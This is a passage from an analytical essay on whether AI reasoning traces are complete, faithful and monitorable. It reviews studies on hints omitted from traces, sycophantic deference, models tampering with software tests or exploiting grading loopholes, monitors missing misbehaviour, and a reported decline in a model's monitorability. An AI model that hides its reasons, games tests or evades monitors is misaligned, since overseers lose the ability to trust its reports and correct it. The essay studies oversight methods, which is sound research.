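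The other test retrains a model to forget one reasoning step, then checks whether the model's answer changes when it responds without a trace. A trace passes if forgetting at least one of its steps changes the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the silent traces that could be tested this way passed. The rule is lenient because a longer trace has more chances to pass, and a trace can pass even if only one of its steps affects the answer.

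Both tests measure whether the trace, or the content of a step, affects the answer. This is close to measuring causal relevance and provides little evidence about completeness. The results show that many silent traces affected the answer, but a trace can pass both tests and still omit what a reviewer wanted to know.

### Drawing more samples

Zaman and Srivastava also tried to separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness directly. They reasoned that if a model omits a hint only because any short account must leave things out, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. If the trace is truly unfaithful, the other attempts should omit the hint too.

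They sampled 128 traces for each question and kept the *n* samples in which the model switched to the hinted answer. If *c* of these disclose the hint, the chance that a random selection of *k* contains at least one disclosure is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. They averaged this over the questions. With the professor's opinion, the average for the model gemma-3-4b rose to nearly 0.9 at 16 samples, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and the black squares, extra samples made little difference. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, improved with all three hints, though most with the professor.

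Zaman and Srivastava's abstract suggests that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness, but this experiment gave the models more attempts, not longer traces. They avoided forcing longer traces because a model may stop early anyway or behave unnaturally when forced to continue. Chen and colleagues had also found that traces omitting a hint tended to be longer than those disclosing it.

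The rising curve is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model discloses a hint at random with a probability of 0.13 each time, the chance that at least one of 16 independent samples discloses it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89 per cent, even if the other traces are pure rationalisations. The steady rise adds no support, because faithful@k by definition cannot fall as *k* increases.

Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the objection that they are picking out favourable samples. They reply that random disclosure would grow similarly for every hint, perhaps from different starting points, whereas the curves they observed had different shapes. But different starting points alone could produce curves of different shapes. In their own counts, when gemma-3-4b gave one answer per question on the largest set, it disclosed the professor's opinion in 246 of 1,427 cases (17.2 per cent) and the metadata in 10 of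 2,282 (0.4 per cent). The table shows what independent random disclosure at those rates would produce.

| Samples | Professor, 17.2% per sample | Metadata, 0.4% per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 53% | 2% |
| 16 | 95% | 7% |
| 32 | over 99% | 13% |

One column rises steeply and the other looks nearly flat, although both come from the same random process. Real questions differ in how readily they lead to disclosure, which would make the average curve rise more slowly. These rates also come from a different sampling method. The calculation shows only that the curves do not rule out random disclosure.

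The judge's errors also accumulate across samples. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, a language model, against their own labels for 100 traces. It marked about 11 per cent of the traces without a disclosure as having one. If such errors were independent across samples, more than 80 per cent of sets of 16 traces without disclosures would contain at least one false positive. The error rate must have been far lower for the metadata hint, since the judge found almost no disclosures of that hint, but false positives could account for some of the rise with the professor's opinion.

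A user normally gets one trace. If that trace omits the hint, it does not help her that another might have included it. Repeated sampling could still be useful to a reviewer who can run the model many times, because she can then test for any hint that appears in even a few traces.

### How much of the hint's effect passes through the trace

A hint can affect the answer directly, or it can affect the trace, which then affects the answer. Zaman and Srivastava estimated each effect separately by combining prompts and traces from different runs. Let *x* be the original prompt, *x*ₕ the prompt with the hint, *c* and *c*ₕ the traces the model wrote for them, and *p* the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over the questions:

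- **Direct effect** = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c). This adds the hint but keeps the old trace.
- **Indirect effect** = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c). This leaves out the hint but substitutes the trace written under its influence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives B a probability of 0.10 after the original prompt and trace. Adding only the line about the professor raises this to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Swapping in only the new trace raises it from 0.10 to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40, so the trace has more influence than the line.

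With the professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the traces did not disclose the hint. The direct effect was sometimes larger. It was usually larger with the metadata hint, while the indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata which reveals the answer encourages the model to rationalise, whereas a subtler hint works through the reasoning. For Qwen-3-32B with the metadata hint, the indirect effect was negative, so the substituted traces made the hinted answer less likely.

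A positive indirect effect does not by itself rule out rationalisation. If a trace ends with "so the answer is B", inserting it into a prompt will raise the probability of B even if the model had already selected B and then generated an argument to justify it. Macar and colleagues' experiment is less open to this objection because the effect built up gradually over the trace and did not all come from the last line.

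A reader who checks the argument in a trace may be able to find the faulty step if most of a hint's effect passes through the trace, but won't learn why the model gave its answer if most of the effect bypasses it.

### Many small pushes

If a hint nudges many small choices, as Macar and colleagues propose, it could change the answer without ever appearing in the trace as a reason. In an invented example, a trace has 21 points at which the model brings up something in favour of either B or C, and the model gives whichever answer has more support. Without the hint, each point favours B with a probability of 0.45, and the model answers B about 32 per cent of the time. With the hint, the probability at each point is 0.55, and the model answers B about 68 per cent of the time. The hint more than doubles the rate of B, although it raises the probability at each point by only 0.10.

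Real traces differ from this in one respect, because each step affects the next, but Zaman and Srivastava did find signs of influence spread across the text. While the models wrote traces that never mentioned the professor, the researchers converted the models' intermediate states into the words those states most favoured. Words related to the hint often appeared among the top five when the model wrote contrasting phrases such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. This method shows that the hint was active at those points, but not that it changed what the model wrote.

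A hint that nudges the reasoning may never be a step in the argument, so a trace may naturally omit it, but the omission can still matter to the reader. In the invented calculation, the hint raised the chance of recalling something that favoured B only from 0.45 to 0.55, so it explains little about why the model recalled one particular fact. It explains much more about why the model answered B rather than C. A reader who asks about each step separately could therefore find every answer adequate and still not learn what changed the result.

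### Reasons and mechanisms in an addition

Zaman and Srivastava object that a hint test imposes an order of importance on the factors behind a decision. Barez and colleagues face the same issue when they ask for all "critical" causes, because someone has to decide which causes are critical.

One of their examples comes from a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, who examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, they found some features that acted like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and others that calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the one, and adding the tens. The model gave this explanation after it had answered, but a trace written before the answer could contain the same account.

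The model's explanation that it carried the one may be all a pupil needs. If she asks why the answer is 95 rather than 85, the carried one is a complete answer, because her question is about arithmetic and not about what happened inside the model. But for a researcher who asks why the network produced 95, the explanation leaves out the lookup features.

"Incomplete" may be too mild a word for this second question, though. If the model writes that it carried the one, but nothing in the network did so, the claim is false. The pupil can ignore this because she is not asking what the model did. Her interests change which question the text has to answer, but they don't make the text an accurate report of the computation.

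*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends the pupil's standard more generally. It argues that people who want an explanation of an answer want reasons that make sense of it, and that a model can supply these without tracing its activations. People can't observe the mechanisms in their brains either. The standard works well for sums, where anyone can check the method, but less well for the answer that followed the professor's opinion, because a reviewer can't tell from good reasons for B whether the model would have chosen B without the hint.

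Barez and colleagues also argue that the comparison with people doesn't justify relaxing the standard. They point out that in important fields one can check human testimony against documents and other evidence, that training can teach a model to hide its objectives, and that researchers may inspect a model's internal states in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. These are reasons to demand accuracy from a model when someone needs to know how it reached a decision, but they don't show that the pupil needs a description of the lookup table.

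In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers compares a trace to thinking out loud. A trace consists of sentences, so it needs less interpretation than a network's internal states. If its steps matched the model's internal steps, the model would in effect be interpreting itself. But Chalmers cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues as evidence that traces often misstate the model's reasons. A trace could also omit the internal step a reader asked about, even if every sentence in it were accurate.

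Luciano Floridi and colleagues are more sceptical that models make inferences that a trace could report. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), they argue that a model's output often looks like abduction, or reasoning from evidence to an explanation, because the model learned from explanations written by people. A person infers fire from smoke because she knows that fires cause smoke, whereas a model may write "fire" after "smoke" because the words often occur together. If they are right, a trace's resemblance to human reasoning is poor evidence that the model used the reasons in it. The trace could still affect the model's output, since later words depend on earlier ones.

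*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) separates three things that people may mean by a model's reasoning: the content of the trace, the path of the model's hidden states, and the extra computation that writing a trace allows. Which of these a researcher treats as primary affects what she tries to explain and, in van Fraassen's terms, which relevance relation she chooses. In addition problems, the carried 1 belongs to an explanation in terms of content, while the lookup features belong to an explanation in terms of hidden states.

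Several philosophical papers are about explaining the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. This is closer to Railton's view than to van Fraassen's, because the explanation exists before anyone asks for it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that philosophers should help clarify the field's concepts, and *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* classifies explanations by, among other things, the level and the time span they cover. These papers can help someone decide what counts as an accurate account of a network, but how much of that account belongs in a trace still depends on the question the trace is meant to answer.

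### What an auditor needs

The reader's purpose matters even more in a hiring decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied racial and gender bias in language models that assess job applicants. A candidate's gender or ethnicity can influence the model's verdict without appearing in the trace. It may instead change how often the model calls a candidate too senior for a mid-level job, and whether the model then mentions the advantages of seniority.

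Suppose a model rejects a woman's job application, and its trace cites her seniority as the reason. That may be enough for an employer who asks why the model rejected her rather than inviting her to an interview. An auditor then submits the same application under a man's name, the model invites him, and the auditor asks why it rejected one and invited the other. Both applications show the same seniority, so by Lipton's difference condition seniority can't explain the different results, and the only relevant difference between the applications is the name.

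The auditor might find that the two traces also differ, because the model treated seniority as a problem in only one of them. Treating seniority as a problem is a real step toward the rejection, like recalling facts after reading a hint. But neither that step nor a longer discussion of seniority would answer her question about what in the application made the difference.

Whether an effect is large enough to matter also depends on the reader. Suppose the model rejects 50 per cent of men and 54 per cent of equally qualified women. The difference of 0.04 is below the 0.08 cut-off that Bürger and colleagues used to select influential factors. For one candidate, it would usually be a small part of the explanation. Over 10,000 applications from women, however, it means 400 additional rejections. An auditor looking for discrimination therefore has good reason to call gender critical, even if it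 explains little of any single decision.

Whether a trace that omits gender is good enough depends on the auditor's interest, but her interest has no effect on whether the model is biased in how it treats the two applications. Karvonen and Marks reduced such bias by changing the model's internal representations.

She also doesn't need to hear about causes that the two cases share, so a trace could be complete for her even if it omits much that Barez and colleagues might consider critical.

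### Predicting the model across many foils

One way to test a trace without choosing a single foil is to check what it lets an observer predict. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used this method both to test traces and to train models. They gave a second language model, the simulator, the original question, the trace, the answer and a changed version of the question, and had it predict the first model's answer to the changed version.

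Each changed question sets up a contrast like the auditor's, between the actual answer and the answer in another case, so testing many changes is like asking many contrastive questions about one trace. If the trace shows what makes the difference, the simulator should predict the new answer correctly. Hase and Potts also had the simulator predict without the trace, since it can sometimes guess from the original answer alone.

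One kind of change removed a cue, such as a professor's opinion, from the prompt, and the other altered the question itself, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. The training rewarded traces that led to correct predictions, partly by having the model rewrite unhelpful traces to state that a cue had influenced it.

For removed cues, Hase and Potts used a score that combines how often the simulator detects a cue's influence when it exists and how often it avoids reporting influence when there is none. Training raised this score by about 35 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b on one benchmark. On a set of logical questions, the simulator detected 12 per cent of the influential cues before training and 87 per cent after, with false reports in fewer than 3 per cent of the other cases. For altered questions, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On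 two of the question sets, this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better traces.

In one example, a woman ate the last doughnut after her husband had said he wanted it, and the user remarks that this was no big deal. Before training, the model wrote in its trace that the act was minor and did not mention the remark. After training, it argued in its trace that the act was wrong, then stated that it would adjust its answer to fit the user's opinion. The model deferred to the user both times, but a reader could predict from the second trace how it would have answered without the remark.

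The training made traces more complete for some questions but not others. Hase and Potts trained models separately on removed cues and altered questions, and found no transfer from one to the other. The gains extended to new cues that favoured an answer, but hardly to cues that discouraged one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. In one experiment, the combined score rose from 34 to 72 per cent for cues favouring an answer and from 53 to 57 per cent for cues against one. A trace can therefore answer many questions of one kind and few of another, so a single simulation score should be reported with a description of the changes used to measure it.

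Hase and Potts also used only questions with two options, so the foil is obvious if a cue changes the answer. With four options, a simulator could learn that a cue mattered and still not know which other answer the model would have given.

Zaman and Srivastava remark that an observer can sometimes reproduce a model's prediction from a trace that omits a hint. She can do so if she only has to predict the answer to the same prompt, but the omission becomes a problem if she must predict the answer with the hint removed. Whether a trace has enough detail for prediction therefore also depends on which cases she has to predict.

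Successful prediction does not guarantee a correct explanation either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes this point about models that predict human choices and write reasons for them. A useful trace may suggest hypotheses, but researchers need further evidence that links it to a stated target of explanation and rules out rationalisation. The same caution applies when a model writes about itself. A trace might help a simulator by mentioning something that merely accompanies the real cause, and it would stop helping if the two no longer occurred together.

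### Traces that mention everything

Rewarding traces for mentioning more can reduce omissions without making the traces more informative. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) show why in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*. The test they used inserts a random word into a question, and if the word changes the model's answer, the explanation should mention it. A model can pass every time by repeating the whole question, without showing which words mattered.

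Their alternative also checks the words that did not change the answer. It measures the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 inserted words change the answer. Explanations that always repeat the question mention all 100, so their mentions don't show which words changed the answer. Explanations that mention 7 of the 10 and 9 of the other 90 do worse on the simple test but have a correlation of about 0.49.

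Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 62 models, with explanations written either before or after the answer. Longer explanations tended to mention more of the words that mattered, but also more that did not, so asking a model to be comprehensive mostly replaced omissions with irrelevant mentions. Larger models made fewer errors of both kinds, which shows that explanations can improve without just getting longer.

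Hase and Potts found something similar when they compared training methods. Rewarding the model's own successful attempts lengthened its traces from 137 to 187 words on average. Rewriting the unhelpful traces kept the average at about 133 words and worked better on new cues. Asking another model for an exhaustive account of its reasoning helped much less than training did.

A trace that mentions everything can be a poor explanation even if all of it is true. To answer the reviewer's question, the trace has to connect the professor's opinion with the choice of B in runs where the opinion made a difference, and only in those runs.

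## Completeness for an overseer: monitorability and disclosure, 2025 to 2026

An overseer may read a model's traces mainly to catch misbehaviour, such as altering a software test so that faulty code passes. The traces can leave out many influences on the model and still serve this purpose, as long as they reveal the misbehaviour. Safety researchers began to judge traces by this standard during 2025.

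### From faithfulness to monitorability

According to Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues argued that researchers should shift from asking whether a trace is faithful to asking whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from it. The second question is more practical because nobody can read a model's internal computation well enough to check a trace against it directly, but researchers can often check a monitor's verdict against what the model did.

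Korbak and colleagues describe faithfulness tests as an indirect measure of monitorability and criticize most of them for covering only simple question answering. These tests also do not distinguish a model that has to write out its reasoning to solve a task from one that merely tends to. A tendency is a weaker basis for oversight because later models may lose it.

Bürger and colleagues, who use Guan and colleagues' definition of monitorability, point out that the experimenter chooses the property to detect. Researchers have tried to detect deliberate underperformance on tests, the influence of biases and hints, and harmless stand-ins such as the use of a particular theorem in a proof. A model's traces can reveal one of these properties but not another, so calling a model "monitorable" means little unless one names the property, much as "why P?" can be unclear without a foil.

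Emmons and colleagues measure something closer to completeness, which they call coverage. A language model grades each trace from 0 to 4 according to whether someone with the user's expertise could follow it to the same output without working out any non-trivial steps. Five models averaged between 95 and 99 per cent of the maximum on difficult questions they had answered correctly.

This is completeness for a reader who wants to reach the answer. A trace that argued for B from start to finish could get full marks while omitting the professor's opinion. Emmons and colleagues make an exception for a multiple-choice trace that admits to guessing, which gets full marks because there was no reasoning to write down. In that case the score rewards an honest report of the process rather than a derivation.

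### Information about an attribute

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, first posted in February 2026, give monitorability a mathematical form. Their framework has four variables:

- **X:** the prompt.
- **Z:** the trace.
- **O:** the output, such as a piece of code.
- **Y:** the attribute of interest, such as whether the code tampers with a test.

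They assume that the prompt influences the trace, that the prompt and trace together influence the output, and that the attribute depends only on the prompt and output. They then compare two ideal monitors, one that sees only the prompt and one that also sees the trace. Each gives the most probable value of Y. The difference in their accuracy is the uplift, δ, and Anwar and colleagues prove that

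0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information between the attribute and the trace, given the prompt. It measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the attribute, on average, for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, even an ideal monitor learns nothing more about the attribute from the trace.

Another result concerns what the trace reveals about the output as a whole:

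I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

A trace's information about the output splits into information about a given attribute of the output and information about everything else in it. A trace that reveals nothing about the output therefore can't help with any attribute. But a trace can reveal a great deal about the output and nothing about the attribute, because all its information may be about the rest of the output.

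### A thousand runs

In an invented example, a model attempts the same coding task 1,000 times. It tampers with a test in 100 of the runs and mentions the tampering in 60 of those 100 traces.

| | Trace mentions tampering | Trace does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Did not tamper | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Someone who sees only the prompt does best by always guessing "no", which is right 90 per cent of the time. A monitor that reads the traces and answers "yes" only when a trace mentions tampering is right in 960 runs, or 96 per cent, an uplift of 6 percentage points.

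The amount of uncertainty the traces remove can be calculated using the entropy of a yes-or-no question, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, where *p* is the probability that the answer is yes. Suppose that only the mentions in the traces give evidence about tampering.

1. Before reading, the probability of tampering is 0.1, and H(0.1) is about 0.47 bits.
2. If the trace mentions tampering, no uncertainty remains.
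3. If it does not, the probability is 40/940, or about 0.043, and the entropy is about 0.25 bits. This happens in 94 per cent of runs.
4. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.94 × 0.25, or about 0.24 bits, so the traces remove about 0.23 of the original 0.47.

The theorem's bound uses natural logarithms, so 0.23 bits becomes 0.16 nats. The bound allows an uplift of up to 0.57, while the real uplift is 0.06. The theorem is therefore most useful for ruling out any uplift, and is of little use for estimating its size.

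The 96 per cent accuracy also makes the monitor seem better than it is, since it misses 40 of the 100 cases of tampering. Of the 940 traces that don't mention tampering, 900 omit nothing on this point because there was no tampering to report, but the overseer can't distinguish them from the 40 that leave it out. She can know how often such traces omit tampering without knowing whether a particular trace is complete.

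A second attribute is whether the model's code sends customer data to an outside address, which it does in 50 of the same runs. These include 3 of the 60 runs whose traces mention tampering and 47 of the other 940, which is 5 per cent of each group. If nothing else in the traces indicates whether the data was sent, reading them removes none of the uncertainty about it. A monitor that always answers "no" catches none of these 50 runs, yet it is right 95 per cent of the time, almost as often as the monitor for tampering.

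### What the overseer asks and what else she can see

An overseer sets the standard of completeness most obviously by choosing Y. This is a case of the interest-relative claim in which the interest comes from the overseer's job. Her question also differs from most of those that philosophers of explanation discuss, because she wants to know *whether* the model tampered. A trace that announces the tampering without giving a reason would answer her question, though it wouldn't explain anything.

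What the overseer needs from the trace depends on what else she can see. In the framework of Anwar and colleagues, the attribute being monitored, here tampering, depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor that could read the code would learn nothing more about it from the trace. Real overseers benefit from traces because code can be long and hard to judge. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that information may be easier to extract from a trace than from an output, and that their analysis doesn't capture this advantage.

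Their assumption also excludes the reviewer's question about the professor. Two runs can have the same hinted prompt and the same answer, B, even though only one would have ended differently without the hint. Whether the hint made the difference depends on how the model reached its answer, which the prompt and output don't determine. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis applies to properties of the computation itself. The framework is therefore more suitable for an overseer who monitors what a model does than for one who investigates why.

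### The overseer's competence

A trace may contain the information an overseer needs in a form she can't use. Anwar and colleagues divide a practical monitor's errors into two kinds. The information gap is the monitor's failure to work out from the trace what the model will do. The elicitation error is its failure to recognise the attribute it is checking for even when given the output, perhaps because the monitor is weak or the attribute is poorly defined. A model that monitors its own traces has no information gap, but it can still make an elicitation error.

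Changing a monitor's instructions can greatly change its judgements of the same reasoning traces. In one experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a Llama model had to detect mathematical answers that exploited a loophole in the grading. With the original instructions, it wrongly flagged 53.1 per cent of the honest attempts. With instructions that explained the loophole and asked for clear evidence, it wrongly flagged 13.4 per cent of the same attempts. This probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the researchers had used those attempts to tune the instructions.

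Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that showing a chain of thought is faithful doesn't establish that it is monitorable, or the reverse. They define monitorability for a stated class of monitors, which must beat a simple baseline on unseen cases.

In their first study, Li and colleagues had three open-weight models analyse code for security flaws. For one of the models, DeepSeek-14B, they looked for evidence that the reasoning in its traces reflected something in the network. They found a direction in its hidden states associated with identifying a vulnerability, and suppressed it while the model worked. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions.

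A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. For DeepSeek-14B they matched the human label in 42 per cent of cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53 per cent. Across the three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When Li and colleagues required the jurors to quote evidence from the code, the jurors accepted almost no analyses as correct.

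Two human annotators given the same material did better than the jury. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.56 with each other, while the jury scored about 0.15 with either of them. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a model's claim that a hidden end-of-text marker would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same marker.

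The hints in the second study were wrong answers attributed to an expert. A monitor with access to the correct answer correctly classified all 22 cases in a test set, half of them cases where the model had switched to the expert's answer. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the monitor didn't need the traces. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the hint's effect inside the network failed. About 73 per cent of the traces mentioned the expert, but Li and colleagues could not establish that the mentions reflected how the hint worked.

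The studies are small, and the first offers only modest evidence of faithfulness because its result for changed verdicts was borderline significant (p = 0.051). Judging a security analysis is also harder than noticing that a model has admitted tampering. Still, the jury's failures show that a monitor can fail even when the text it reads contains everything relevant. Li and colleagues warn that researchers who blame the traces for such failures may waste effort making them longer.

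Completeness still depends partly on the reader's competence. A proof that skips a step may be complete for an expert, who would supply the step without thinking, and incomplete for a student. Emmons and colleagues account for this by grading coverage against the user's level of expertise. But a reader who has every step and still accepts a bad argument needs better judgment or outside evidence, and a fuller trace may only make the argument more persuasive.

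### The stakes

The stakes affect how far the overseer can rely on a trace that doesn't mention tampering. Suppose she can check any run by hand, and a check always reveals tampering. In the invented example, checking all 940 runs whose traces don't mention tampering would catch 40 cases that she would miss if she ignored those runs.

If missing one case is as bad as having to make 20 checks, ignoring the silent runs is as bad as making 800 checks, and she should leave them alone. If missing one case is as bad as making 50 checks, ignoring them is as bad as making 2,000, and she should check them all. The traces contain the same information about the same question in both settings, but they are good enough only in the first.

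Korbak and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what level of monitorability is enough for safety in a given field. Accuracy alone doesn't determine it. For example, a monitor that raises many false alarms may still be useful if the model can easily try again. For the most serious risks, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes what a developer would need for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer would have to show, among other things, that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing a trace, which the traces themselves can't establish, however detailed they are.

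The stakes therefore mostly determine how reliable a set of traces must be. High stakes can also make smaller influences worth mentioning, as they did for the auditor of hiring decisions.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders cannot apply any of these standards without evidence from the developers. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose that developers report on five conditions with each model release or every quarter.

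| Condition | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model writes a trace and needs it for complex reasoning | Raw traces and details of the model's design, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read the trace | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The trace reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour it misses |
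| The trace adds to what the model's actions reveal | The monitor's performance with actions only, traces only, and both |

They chose these disclosures from 21 candidates using scores they assigned themselves, after about ten researchers had been consulted for an earlier version. They audited Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that all three fully disclosed the last item but only partly disclosed the other four. The companies also use different tests, which makes their models hard to compare.

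Davies and Bearman describe the conditions as a chain in which the later ones depend on the earlier. Read strictly, the chain requires too much faithfulness. Forty of the traces in the tampering example conceal what the model did, but the monitor still gains from reading all of them. It is better to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and measure detection separately, as the proposal does. The last condition corresponds to the point about what else the overseer can see, since a trace is of little use to her if it only repeats what the model's actions already show.

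OpenAI made a prominent disclosure of this kind in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its traces. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports the decrease in monitorability "across most output token lengths", so shorter outputs alone probably don't explain it.

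OpenAI notes that the finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is reassuring only to the extent that the flagging method detects misbehaviour equally well in both models. If the method relied on reasoning traces, some of the drop could be because Astra's traces reveal less.

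Davies and Bearman cite media reports suggesting that Astra has a "looped transformer" design, which lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. Disclosure alone may not preserve monitorability, since OpenAI reported that it had declined and released the model anyway.

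### Summaries in place of traces

Davies and Bearman mention two reasons for developers to withhold raw traces: competitors could train their own models on them, and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend raw access only for qualified outsiders such as governments, accredited researchers and independent evaluators. Several developers set a precedent in 2026 by giving METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to raw traces for a pilot risk assessment.

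Other readers often get a summary. Li and colleagues point out that summarising may remove expressions of doubt, abandoned attempts and corrections, which a monitor would need to judge the model's confidence. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add claims that the trace doesn't support. They did not test any summaries, so these possibilities remain to be measured.

Under the information-theoretic framework, a summary written from only the prompt and the trace can't contain more information about tampering than they do. If the summaries kept only 30 of the 60 mentions of tampering, a reader would catch 30 cases instead of 60, and her accuracy would fall from 96 to 93 per cent. A summary can still help a less competent reader, who might otherwise overlook a mention in a long or badly written trace. In one incident report, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations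 beside the agents' original traces, so readers can compare the two.

Li and colleagues suggest that anyone making a claim about oversight should state which property it concerns, what kind of text was examined, and which steps in the argument researchers have tested. In their example, a university audits a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. Based on their second study, the university may use the monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in similar cases, but it may not present the traces to students as accounts of how the assistant reached its answers.

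### The question nobody asked

An overseer often doesn't know what to ask. In the invented example, she asked about tampering but not about customer data. If a trace is complete when it answers her questions, the developer could make the traces complete by having the model mention tampering every time, even while it sent out customer data in one run in twenty. She could also make the traces complete by asking fewer questions, and if she asked none, every trace would be complete. Kitcher and Salmon feared that an asker could make anything relevant, but here something important counts as irrelevant because she didn't think to ask about it.

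An overseer can need information she never asks about, which answers part of the objection. If she is responsible for customers' data, a trace that omits the leak is incomplete for her. The definition still holds, but she has no way to apply it, because she can't check a trace for something she hasn't thought of.

One remedy is to fix a set of questions in advance. Davies and Bearman want developers to test their monitors on standard scenarios that share a set of threats, so that an overseer can't shorten the list to suit herself and outsiders can compare models. Davies and Bearman report that every failure described in the literature violates at least one of their five conditions, but they don't claim that the conditions are exhaustive. A published list encourages developers to optimise for it. To reduce this risk, they specify what to report and leave the choice of test open, which makes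 results harder to compare. Success on the listed questions also may not carry over to others, as Hase and Potts found with cues for and against an answer.

Another remedy is to contrast the model's action with a norm by asking why it acted as it did rather than as its instructions permitted. This single question covers many kinds of misconduct, including some that nobody has listed. If the model had no permission to send data anywhere, for example, the question covers a data leak even if the overseer never thought of one. OpenAI's tests of whether Astra stays within its "authorized scope" apply the same idea to behaviour.

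This approach is only as good as the norm it uses. Instructions may fail to forbid something harmful, and a monitor asked to find "anything not permitted" has to detect a vague attribute, which is one source of the elicitation error. The overseer also has to discover that the model broke the rules before she can ask why. A norm that covers only actions doesn't rule out bad reasons for permitted actions. Answering B is allowed in a multiple-choice test, so the reviewer would need a norm that also covers choosing B out of deference to a professor.

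The remaining reply is to keep a standard that doesn't depend on any question. Anwar and colleagues offer one when they train models to increase I(O; Z | X), the trace's information about the whole output. For each prompt, the model writes 16 traces and outputs. It earns more reward when an output is more probable after its own trace than after the average trace in the group:

reward = log p(output | own trace) − log (average of p(output | trace) over all 16 traces).

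If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other 15, the average is about 0.14 and the reward, before scaling, is about 1.7. Computing this reward doesn't require anyone to name an attribute. Anwar and colleagues prove that if training only adds information about the output to the traces, monitorability can't get worse for any attribute and must improve for at least one.

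They tried this on three tasks with loopholes that let a model earn reward without doing the task properly. On two of them, ordinary training for task success made the monitor much less accurate, although nothing rewarded the model for fooling it. Adding a reward for passing the monitor made matters worse on all three. Adding the information reward as well kept the monitor more accurate and reduced the models' use of the loopholes. Coverage on the programming task then averaged 2.6 out of 4, compared with 0.8 after training for task success alone.

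Their mathematics task also shows that coverage can't be the general standard. Rewarding the model for passing the monitor raised coverage from 2.1 to 3.3, but the monitor became worse at detecting the loophole.

Judging a trace by its information about the output has limits. The attribute that improves may not be the one that matters, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the traces would ever reveal the leak. A trace that only copied the output would contain all the information about it but explain nothing, though Anwar and colleagues saw little copying in ordinary training. Even a perfect derivation scores zero when the answer is already certain. If a model always answers 30 cm when asked for the perimeter of the triangle, for example, the trace has no uncertainty to remove. The standard doesn't require choosing an attribute, but it still assumes a reader who wants to predict what the model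 will do.

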